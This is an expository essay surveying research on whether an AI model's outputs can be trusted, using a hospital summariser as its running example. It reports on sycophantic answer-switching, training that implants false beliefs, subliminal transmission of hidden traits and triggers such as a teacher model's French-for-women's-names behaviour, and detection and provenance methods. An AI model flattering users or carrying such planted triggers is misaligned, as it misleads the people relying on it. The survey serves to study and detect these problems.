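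The researchers then compared activations for the same answer under different instructions. They found a few directions that changed with the instruction and removed them from the probe, which raised its AUROC on the reversed question to 0.802. So the activations still separated right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' replies often did not.

Sycophancy is a harder case. Ying and colleagues put science questions to Llama-3.3-70B, then asked again as a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a different answer. The model sometimes switched to that answer. Probes fitted on the five kinds of truth detected these switches with an AUROC of only about 0.55. A probe fitted on examples of every kind, including switches, did well on all of them. The activations therefore contained the information, but the researchers needed labelled examples of sycophancy to find it.

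*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tests whether a correctness probe tracks the facts or the model's own judgement when the two disagree. Lu collected right and wrong answers from four models and asked each model whether its own answers were correct. Lu then selected the cases where a model had confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. A probe that tracks the facts should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones.

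Lu fitted probes on outside labels for either mathematics or film questions and tested them on the other subject. In all eight comparisons, most pairs (57% to 87%) had the higher probe score on the wrong answer that the model endorsed. Because the models' judgements usually agreed with the facts, probes fitted to the facts had largely learned to detect the judgements. Lu selected cases of confident disagreement, which may be rare in ordinary use, and the largest model had 14 billion weights. The experiment still shows why a good score on ordinary questions can't establish what a probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends test cases in which the possible targets differ.

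A model can also have wrong information that it doesn't contradict. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a falsehood as true, for example that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model used the false temperature when writing software for an oven, and models trained this way mostly defended their false facts when another model argued against them. In tests with probes, the activations for such falsehoods often resembled those for genuine knowledge.

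When the researchers put a falsehood only in the prompt, the probes could still distinguish its activations from those for real knowledge. They could also do this for falsehoods that conflicted with basic science, such as a false law of gravity, even after the model was trained on the invented documents. This suggests that the probes were partly detecting conflict with other things the model had learned. A plausible mistake that appears consistently in the training data may not create such a conflict.

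Medical advice can become wrong in the same way. If doctors revise the recommended dose of a drug next year, a summariser that has learned the old dose will process it exactly as before, and the hospital's probe will give it the same score. Detecting the error requires comparing the dose with the new guideline, so the monitors that AI laboratories run in production would also miss it if they read only the activations.

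## Proving accuracy from the weights

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, whereas a probe scores one answer at a time and a circuit usually describes what a model did on the inputs researchers tried. If a supplier could prove from the weights that its model is right at least 95% of the time, a hospital could rely on that figure without knowing how the supplier trained the model. Researchers have produced proofs of this kind for some very small networks.

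### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and the models differed only in their random seeds.

The simplest proof is to run a model on every possible list and count the right answers. The number of lists is

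$$64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

which a computer can get through easily. The count gives the model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, and nobody needs to understand how the model works. But each extra position multiplies the number of lists by 64. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{20}$ possible inputs that are just four tokens long. At a million inputs a second, checking them all would take about three million years, and a patient's notes can run to thousands of tokens.

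A shorter proof has two parts. The first is a theorem stating that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure above the model's true accuracy. If $C(w)$ is the result of the calculation and $A(w)$ is the accuracy of a model with weights $w$, then

$$C(w) \le A(w) \quad \text{for every } w$$

The second part is the calculation on one model's weights. The theorem covers every set of weights for this architecture, so it could be used on all 151 models. It would also apply to an identical copy of the weights that had ended up on a disk by chance.

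Gross and colleagues studied the models' inner workings to find a short calculation that still proved a high accuracy. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so in the list 17, 42, 9, 30, almost all the attention goes to 42. The head then copies what it attends to into the answer.

This let them check far fewer lists. They proved that a model must get a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. Each simpler list keeps the original's largest and last numbers and contains at most one other number from it, as in (17, 42, 17, 30) and (9, 42, 9, 30). There are at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ ways to choose these three numbers. The proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average and takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every list.

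The researchers tried 102 proof strategies in all. The table shows five of them, with the guaranteed accuracy averaged over the 151 models.

| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Check pairs of numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Check pairs, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |
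| Check pairs, with a cruder approximation | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The models are the same in every row, and only the strength of the guarantee changes. Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees largely because they handle parts of the network separately. Suppose one part lowers the right answer's score by 5 on some lists and raises it by 5 on the rest, while another part does the reverse. The two effects always cancel, but someone who checks each part alone must allow for −5 from both, a total of −10 that can never occur.

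The strategies also work on longer lists. On another 604 models, which handled up to 20 numbers, the proof based on three numbers still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy for the longest lists and took less than two minutes. Gross and colleagues estimate that checking every list of 20 numbers would take about a billion trillion times as much computing as training GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

These proofs avoid a weakness of circuits, which can mislead people when they fit only part of a model's behaviour. In a proof, researchers treat whatever they can't explain as if it reduced accuracy as much as possible, so a poor explanation lowers the guaranteed accuracy but never makes the guarantee false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should give a higher guarantee from a shorter proof.

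A buyer would still learn more about average accuracy from an ordinary test. The average model makes about one mistake in 1,250 lists, and testing it on a few thousand random lists would be enough to show that its accuracy is well above 95.3%. But the proof doesn't depend on which lists happen to be sampled, and it covers kinds of list too rare to turn up in a test.

### Small errors that accumulate

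Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of small, unexplained errors as a key obstacle to short proofs. One simple pattern described the attention head's tendency to attend more to larger numbers, with only a small error. But this tendency comes from several matrices multiplied together. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't reinforce each other.

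More layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for the allowance. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be the largest possible error after layer $\ell$, $\delta_\ell$ the error that layer $\ell$ adds, and $K_\ell$ the most by which it can magnify an error it receives:

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

If each layer can add an error of up to 0.01 and double earlier errors, the upper bound on the total error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 10.23 after ten. After 60 layers it exceeds $10^{16}$, even if the real error is tiny.

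The same paper also addresses the problem that people had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. It shows how a crosscoder could, in principle, supply the explanation automatically. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations of many layers with a single dictionary of features. The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, and got a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

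Part of the error arises when several features affect one neuron. The researchers penalised such overlaps while training the crosscoder, which raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%. The crosscoder still reproduced the activations almost as well. The bounds for whole models are still too weak to use, and Rio has about 12,000 times as many weights as the model they studied.

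### What a proof takes from outside the weights

Even a perfect proof of accuracy needs a distribution of inputs, a definition of a correct answer and a model of the computer's arithmetic, none of which is in the weights. Gross and colleagues assumed that every list was equally likely, defined the correct answer as the largest number in the list, and treated the computer's arithmetic as exact.

The choice of distribution can change the result a great deal. The models in their study don't copy numbers below about 7 reliably. Suppose, for simplicity, that a proof guarantees the right answer whenever the largest number is at least 7 and guarantees nothing for other lists. If users draw their numbers evenly from 0 to 63, the guaranteed accuracy is

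$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{64}\right)^4 \approx 99.99\%$$

If they draw them evenly from 0 to 9, it is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{10}\right)^4 \approx 76\%$$

Gross and colleagues point out that their proofs bound accuracy separately for each group of inputs, so anyone who knows how common each group is can recalculate the overall bound using the same weights and proof. A hospital could do the same with a proof about its summariser, but it would have to get the frequencies from its own records.

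Correctness is harder to define for a summariser than for a list of numbers. Nobody has written down exactly what makes a summary of a patient's notes correct. A supplier could try to prove something narrower, such as that every dose in the summary also appears in the notes. For questions about the world, the definition also has to change when the facts do, as when Kazakhstan renamed its capital.

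Real chips round their results, so a proof about exact arithmetic needs a correction. If the proven accuracy is $b$, Gross and colleagues show that the accuracy on a real machine is at least

$$b - \varepsilon - \varepsilon'$$

Here $\varepsilon$ allows for rounding in the calculation of the bound, and $\varepsilon'$ for the difference in accuracy between the ideal model and the real one. If each were 0.1 percentage points, a guarantee of 95.3% would fall to 95.1%. They expect that existing methods can find such limits but leave this to future work.

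### Robustness proofs and deployed networks

Most formal verification of neural networks aims to prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an input can't change the network's answer. For an image classifier, this might mean that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A program called a verifier tries to prove this for all such altered images at once.

One common method replaces each number with a range. For example, a neuron with inputs 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and 1 has a total of 3.5. If each input can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the total must lie between 3.35 and 3.65. The verifier passes this range to the next layer and repeats the process through the final layer. If the lowest possible score for the original label is above the highest possible score for any other, no allowed change can alter the label.

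A robust answer may still be wrong. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. Robustness also concerns the neighbourhood of one input, so proving it for a few hundred images is little evidence of accuracy on the rest.

Researchers have recently applied these methods to descriptions of a model's internals. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to find circuits in image models with guarantees over whole ranges of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends observations about a transformer's attention on one input to all inputs within a set distance of it.

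Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified single layers of language models, mainly the 2019 model GPT-2. They proved upper bounds on how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations could differ from the real ones when words were replaced with synonyms. These bounds were substantial and grew in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer cut its bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest after the rewording.

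Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when the researchers replaced a single word. Ladner and Althoff hope to join the guarantees for separate layers into one for the whole model, but the ranges they can verify are still too small, at one layer by a factor of about five. The combined guarantee would still cover the model's robustness and the quality of the description, so a hospital would have to find out separately how often the model is right.

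These proofs are useful only if they apply to the network as deployed. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if it never approves a false claim about the network in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if it never approves a false claim about the deployed network, whose outputs depend on the order in which a machine adds numbers and how it rounds them.

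The researchers prove that a verifier that is sound in theory can be unsound in practice. To test verifiers, they built classifiers of handwritten digits that behaved differently on different machines. The same network could be right on 98.11% of test images with one set-up and 0.11% with another. Each of the eight verifiers missed the planted behaviour in some of the networks. Running a verifier at higher precision wouldn't solve the problem, because the deployed network would still use its usual arithmetic.

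This deliberately designed case is the most extreme example of identical weights with different reliability. Ordinary models vary much less between machines, but even a tiny difference can make a robustness proof fail. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce. It also notes that the standard file formats for sharing networks omit implementation details that a verifier would need.

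Covering every possible order of addition would probably take too much computation. Szász and colleagues think practical verifiers will have to make strong assumptions about the machine. If a machine always adds in the same order, the method of ranges is sound for the deployed network as long as the verifier uses that order and the machine's rounding rules. A hospital that wanted such a proof would therefore first have to choose its software and hardware and keep them unchanged.

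A proof would also have to account for exactly what the hardware does. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the rounding rules and order of addition on three generations of Nvidia chips. This let them reproduce the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor in all their tests. Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in a language model, but a full proof would have to cover the other steps too.

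### Estimates without sampling

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might deal with accumulating errors by giving up the worst-case guarantee and estimating what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to do this by estimating a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs.

To see how this can work, take a neuron with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and two independent random inputs that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The neuron's total also has mean 0, and its variance is $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. A standard formula gives the average after ReLU turns negative totals into zero:

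$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40$$

In later layers, the activations depend on one another and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) correct for this with cumulants, a family of statistics that begins with means, variances and covariances. Their algorithm approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer.

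The researchers tested their method on networks with random weights. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The researchers also proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, their best method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. The proof covers the average error over many random networks, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular one.

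The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, its estimates were typically within 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. That many samples would almost certainly include no such event.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why knowing a model's structure can help so much. Suppose a note summariser makes a dangerous mistake only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of the mistake is $10^{-18}$, and a tester would need about $10^{18}$ random notes to estimate it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately, using about three million notes in total, and multiply them.

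These estimates also depend on things outside the weights. The random networks' inputs followed a known formula, but patients' notes don't. To estimate how often a real model causes harm, ARC would need a second program to check each output for harm, and it accepts that this program would be imperfect.

Trained networks are the larger problem. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make complicated relationships between activations important, including some the present algorithm ignores. ARC suspects the algorithm will need advice about which relationships to track. In one version of the plan, another program would monitor training and produce this advice as the structure forms.

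The training history would help prove a model's accuracy, even though the weights determine what the model does. Suppose a developer tries a million random sets of weights and keeps the one with the strangest behaviour. Someone who watched the search would know that the result was unusual, but might have no short way to show this from the weights alone.

It isn't clear that anyone can find the necessary advice. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that deciding which parts of a model's behaviour to explain is crucial and seems extremely hard. A commenter replied that ARC's plan has since become more concrete and may avoid this step. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights, where training changes only the second layer.

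## Training history as evidence about untested behaviour

ARC hopes that a record of training will make a model's behaviour easier to estimate, even though the weights already determine that behaviour. Such a record could help because people can't always work out what follows from the information they have. For example, a 600-digit number determines its prime factors, but if someone made it by multiplying two 300-digit primes, no published method would recover them in a reasonable time. If that person reveals the primes, other people learn something new, although the number hasn't changed.

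A hospital inspecting a model is in a similar position. Training history has no separate influence on how often a fixed set of weights is right, so an observer who could compute every output and check it against the facts would have no use for it. The hospital can check only a sample, and has to infer the rest. Let $T$ stand for its test results, $h$ for the training history and $x$ for a patient's notes that it hasn't tested. It can then happen that

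$$\Pr(\text{correct on } x \mid T, h) \neq \Pr(\text{correct on } x \mid T)$$

These probabilities describe what the hospital should expect, given what it knows. Learning the model's training history changes that expectation but does not change the model.

### Contaminated test scores

Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 on a medical exam, and the hospital has narrowed its accuracy on questions of this kind to either 90% or 60%. If the developer kept the exam out of the training data, the hospital can compare how well each figure predicts 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones:

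$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^{90}\left(\frac{0.1}{0.4}\right)^{10} \approx 6.7 \times 10^{9}$$

The score favours 90% over 60% by about 7 billion to one.

Now suppose the training data included an answer sheet for the exam, with ten wrong answers, and the model memorised it. The model will score 90 whether it would get 90% or 60% of new questions right, so the score isn't evidence for either figure over the other. Researchers call this problem contamination.

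Two hospitals could use models with identical weights but have different information about how the model was trained. Suppose one knows that an exam's answer sheet leaked into the training data, while the other believes that the developer kept the exam secret. The model will do equally well on new questions at both hospitals, but only the first hospital knows to ignore the exam score.

Usually a buyer isn't sure whether a leak happened. Let $c$ be the probability that it did, and assume that a leak would always produce a score of exactly 90. A model with 90% accuracy has a 13.2% chance of scoring exactly 90 without a leak, and a model with 60% accuracy has almost none, so the score favours 90% by a factor of roughly

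$$\frac{0.132\,(1-c) + c}{c}$$

| Probability of a leak | How strongly the score favours 90% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 billion to 1 |
| 0.01% | 1,320 to 1 |
| 1% | 14 to 1 |
| 10% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 |

The first row uses the exact calculation. Even a 1% probability of a leak removes nearly all of the score's value as evidence. The drop would be less steep if a leak could produce many different scores, because a score of exactly 90 would then be weaker evidence of a leak. Still, a training record that reduced the probability of a leak from 1% to 0.01% would make the same score about 94 times stronger as evidence.

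An inspector could look for a leak by checking whether the model gives the exam's wording an unusually high probability. This works better if the model trained on the exam recently. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which a text's probability rose sharply after the model first trained on it and then gradually fell back. The hospital could avoid the problem by testing the model on 500 cases from its own records, if the supplier has never had them. But its doctors would still check only for the kinds of mistake they had thought of.

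### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and Rio's developer says it trained its model partly this way. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can pick up traits that its teacher's outputs don't appear to contain.

Researchers told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a second copy on the rest. The second copy was never told that it loved owls. When asked for its favourite animal, it said the owl about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards.

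The teacher and the student had to come from the same starting model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that numbers from GPT-4.1 didn't pass the preference on to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this. If two models start from the same weights, then under certain conditions, training one to match the other's outputs moves its weights in a similar direction, even when the outputs concern something else. They concluded that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave.

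Independent researchers have confirmed the effect, but it varies widely. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with animals and then tried actors and politicians. A Qwen student whose teacher had a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against about 0.06% for a student with an ordinary teacher. A Gemma model showed a smaller effect, and a Ministral model showed almost none. For some animals, the preference became weaker. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers written by a teacher with a preference for pandas from numbers written by an ordinary one. Its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

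In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small set of extra weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), think it goes too far to call the effect a LoRA artifact. With about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter chose the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But the effect grew with the number of different sequences, and training all the weights needed far more of them to produce it. Tang, Anand and Paulo, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), also passed on a preference while training all of a small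 model's weights.

Nief and colleagues' other main finding matters more for testing. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals, but the rate fell to 0.9% when the prompt identified it as Qwen. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. A tester who used only the Qwen prompt would have concluded that the model was unusually unlikely to mention wolves. Feng and colleagues found that the choice of question also mattered. Many of their student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite animal when answering everyday questions.

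More recent experiments show that a teacher can pass its preference to a student that started from a different model, though usually much more weakly. Tang and colleagues tested small models whose random starting weights and order of training data they could compare. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

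*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student can match those numbers by learning the same shift. If the student is a copy of the teacher, the shift also makes it love owls, but another model may represent owls by a different direction. When the researchers removed the shift from a teacher that still had its instruction, students mostly did not pick up the preference.

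Dubiński and colleagues showed that distillation can transmit skills in the same way, and so can affect a model's reliability. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer ordinary requests unrelated to counting or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers improved its counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. When the researchers trained only the attention weights in both models, the student reached 59.8%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6%.

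Researchers trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student model trained only on numbers from the teacher answered in French on 23.5% of requests with women's names and on none with men's names. Tests that used no women's names would not have revealed this behaviour.

A supplier could therefore publish its entire training set and still leave out the most important fact, which is what kind of model wrote it. If the hospital knew about the teacher, it could test for the teacher's known faults. It should also test for related traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes pick up a trait related to the teacher's more strongly than the trait itself.

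Testing the teacher isn't always enough either. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on invented documents to give them a preference for bears. The preference was about equally strong whether the documents mentioned it at the start or at the end, but teachers trained on documents that mentioned it at the start passed on much less of it. The researchers conclude that predicting what a teacher will pass on requires examining the teacher's own training data.

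### Traces of fine-tuning

An inspector who can't get an honest account of a model's training may be able to recover part of its training history from its activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran the same random web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the first five tokens and averaged the differences over 10,000 texts.

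The differences were related to the fine-tuning, even though the web text was not. When the researchers translated the differences into words, they got "Culinary" for a model fine-tuned on invented documents about baking, and "cat" and "kitty" for one fine-tuned on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured cats. Adding the differences to a model's activations made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

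The researchers then gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the general subject for 91% of them after at most five exchanges with the models. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The first agent got most of the details right for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

The method needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, which a supplier may not provide. It also depends on all the fine-tuning data being about one subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agent's average grade fell below the level that counted as identifying the subject. General training for conversation left little or no trace. Training a summariser on a wide range of medical and other text might therefore leave no readable trace, and a supplier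 could deliberately hide the subject of its fine-tuning by mixing in unrelated data.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that uses only the changes in a student model's weights to identify a trait the student picked up subliminally. The method requires the starting model but not the training data. Such inspection could reduce the need for a supplier's account of the training, at least for traits the inspector can put into words.

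### Testing which model descends from which

Inspectors have been more successful at determining whether one model descends from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Two models that started from different random weights would therefore have similar neurons in the same positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned copy normally keeps its parent's order.

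The test pairs each neuron in one model with the most similar one in the other and checks whether their positions match. Among 21 models with the same architecture, it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. It worked even on a model that had started from its parent's weights and trained on another 750 billion tokens. Someone could defeat the test by shuffling the neurons, so the researchers built a second test that lines up the neurons first. The second test also identified every related pair they tried, but it doesn't give an exact probability of a false alarm.

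Weights can also reveal finer differences. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models. They could tell whether two models had unrelated origins, were different sizes in one developer's series, or shared a parent. Among models with the same parent, they could detect differences in the amount of later training data and in the training method.

Other tests need only the suspected copy's outputs. One, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, relies on models remembering later training examples better than earlier ones. A developer who recorded the order of the examples can check whether another model assigns higher probability to the later ones. The researchers tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned models. In all but six cases, a correlation between training order and probability as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most about once in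 100 million times.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) identifies related models by their inherited mistakes, much as scholars trace the descent of manuscripts through copying errors. The researchers choose multiple-choice questions on which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely give. If another model gives the same wrong answers, it is probably related to the original. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, the method identified 87.8% of related ones. The researchers assume that nobody has altered the model to escape the test.

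A hospital could use such tests to learn from a related model's record. If other users have found that the parent model misreads a certain unit, the hospital would be sensible to check whether its copy does too. But the tests show where a model's weights came from, which is only part of its history. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random starting weights differed, even if one learned from the other's outputs. Their test could show that two models share a parent, but not that one learned from the other.

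### Many histories for one file

No method can recover a model's full training history from its weights, because different histories can produce the same weights. A developer might train on 10 trillion tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are $10^{50{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible texts of that length, but only about $10^{1{,}900{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible files for a model with Rio's 397 billion weights at 16 bits each. If one fixed procedure turned each text into a file, many texts would have to produce the same file as another text.

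Most of those texts would be gibberish, but the same thing can happen in more ordinary ways. If a model already predicts a document almost perfectly, training on it produces only tiny changes to the weights, which the computer may round to zero. The document is then part of the model's history but leaves no trace for an inspector to find. Two documents with the same wording also have the same effect on the weights, even if a doctor wrote one and a model with an odd habit wrote the other.

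In practice, matching files are unlikely to have unrelated histories, because even a different random seed normally produces different weights. If two suppliers deliver identical files and only one says it trained the model for months on medical text, then most likely one supplier copied the other or somebody's account is false, though comparing the files can't establish which.

Developers often publish a hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a matching hash doesn't show that the stated training procedure produced the weights. With ordinary software, someone could repeat the procedure and compare the results, but repeated training runs don't reproduce a model bit for bit. They also say that existing records are poorly suited to models that have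 several parents, as Rio does.

### Training stories

Even if a supplier could prove every detail of its account of the training, the hospital would still need a reason to think that this training produces a model that behaves well on notes nobody has tested. In *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that developers set out such reasons in a "training story". *CharlotteS's Shortform* summarises a training story as a goal and a rationale. The goal describes what kind of model the developer wants, including how it should work inside, and the rationale explains why the training should produce such a model.

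For the hospital's summariser, the goal might be a model that finds each drug's dose and unit in the notes and copies them. The rationale might be that the training notes used many layouts and units, so no simpler method would have worked on all of them. A critic could object to the goal because a model that only copies might repeat a doctor's obvious mistake. They could also object to the rationale, since nearly all the training notes may have used milligrams, and a model that ignored units would then have done almost as well.

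Developers can use inspection to support a training story while training is still going on. *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* reproduces one of Hubinger's examples, in which developers use interpretability tools mainly to check that training is steering the model away from pursuing goals of its own. If they find signs that it isn't, they can stop training. Theoretical results also show that some hidden behaviours can be infeasible to find by inspecting a finished model, even with all its weights.

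The main objection to training stories is that someone can know how a developer trained a model without knowing what the model learned. Li and colleagues knew exactly how they had trained their bracket models, but they still had to test the models, or examine their attention, to find out whether each had learned the counting rule or the nesting rule. They could have used a training story to explain why the models would do well on familiar strings, but not to predict what a particular model would do with a string on which the two rules give different answers.

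Subliminal learning is an even more awkward case. Before 2025, a developer who fine-tuned a model on lists of numbers had good reason to expect that it would get better at continuing lists and that its preferences among animals would stay the same. The developer could have described the data and the procedure accurately and still been wrong about how training works. A more detailed record of the numbers wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

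Developers can test a rationale by repeating the training, or just the much cheaper fine-tuning, and examining the resulting models. If 19 out of 20 summarisers fine-tuned in the same way read an unusual unit correctly, a hospital with a twenty-first has good reason to expect that its model will too. However, once somebody has thought of the unusual unit, it is easier to test the hospital's own model on a few notes that contain it. Repeated training is more useful for finding behaviours that nobody had thought of, since the hospital can check its own model for any fault that appears in one of the 20.

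## What can justify trust in a model's outputs

A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes can test the model, inspect its weights and ask how the developer trained it. The hospital still has to decide how much of this evidence it needs before a doctor may rely on a summary without rereading the notes. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such trust should rest on evidence of good performance or on an understanding of how the model works.

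### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism applies process reliabilism to computers. Its main defender is Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if most of its outputs are true, or at least scientifically valid. He adds that reliability is a tendency to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including some that may not have come up yet, and not just a good record.

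Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán looks for signs of it, which he calls reliability indicators. He sorts them into technical performance, scientific practice and social assessment.

Technical performance includes accuracy on new data, sound methods of collecting data, and a history of success with similar techniques. Durán gives the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, as an example of a system that lacked it. The manufacturer hadn't tested the software thoroughly, the error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup mechanism to limit the harm when the software failed.

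Scientific practice concerns how well a system incorporates accepted theories and expert knowledge. Social assessment happens when other scientists debate the outputs, try to replicate them and compare them with what they already know. Durán illustrates both with the arthritis drug baricitinib. In 2020, researchers proposed it as a treatment for COVID-19 after finding it with BenevolentAI's software, which searches a large graph of known links between diseases, genes and drugs. Other scientists then warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, especially in people with poor immune systems. Durán reports that the original team largely accepted this concern, and that later laboratory tests supported the proposal. He thinks the debate helped establish when people could rely on the software.

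Durán contrasts this with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to label people as criminals or non-criminals from photographs of their faces. They used more than 1,850 photographs and reported an AUROC of 0.954. Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, but AUROC isn't the share of correct labels. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. This suggests the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that its outputs could justify believing that a person is a criminal, because the network had no connection to the law or to research on crime.

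Durán also uses this network to argue against transparency, the view that we can justify an output by showing how the algorithm's internal functions produced it. An inspector could trace exactly how the network got from the curve of a mouth to the label "criminal" and still have no reason to think the label was true. Durán considers it circular to justify an output by pointing to the same functions that computed it.

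This is a good objection to trusting a result merely because someone can retrace the calculation, but inspection can do more than retrace it. An inspector who found that the network was responding to the lighting would have a reason to distrust it. Proofs of accuracy also use the weights, and they aren't circular because the definition of a right answer comes from outside the model. Durán himself allows in a footnote that an explanation could in principle show whether a network relies on features that experts consider relevant.

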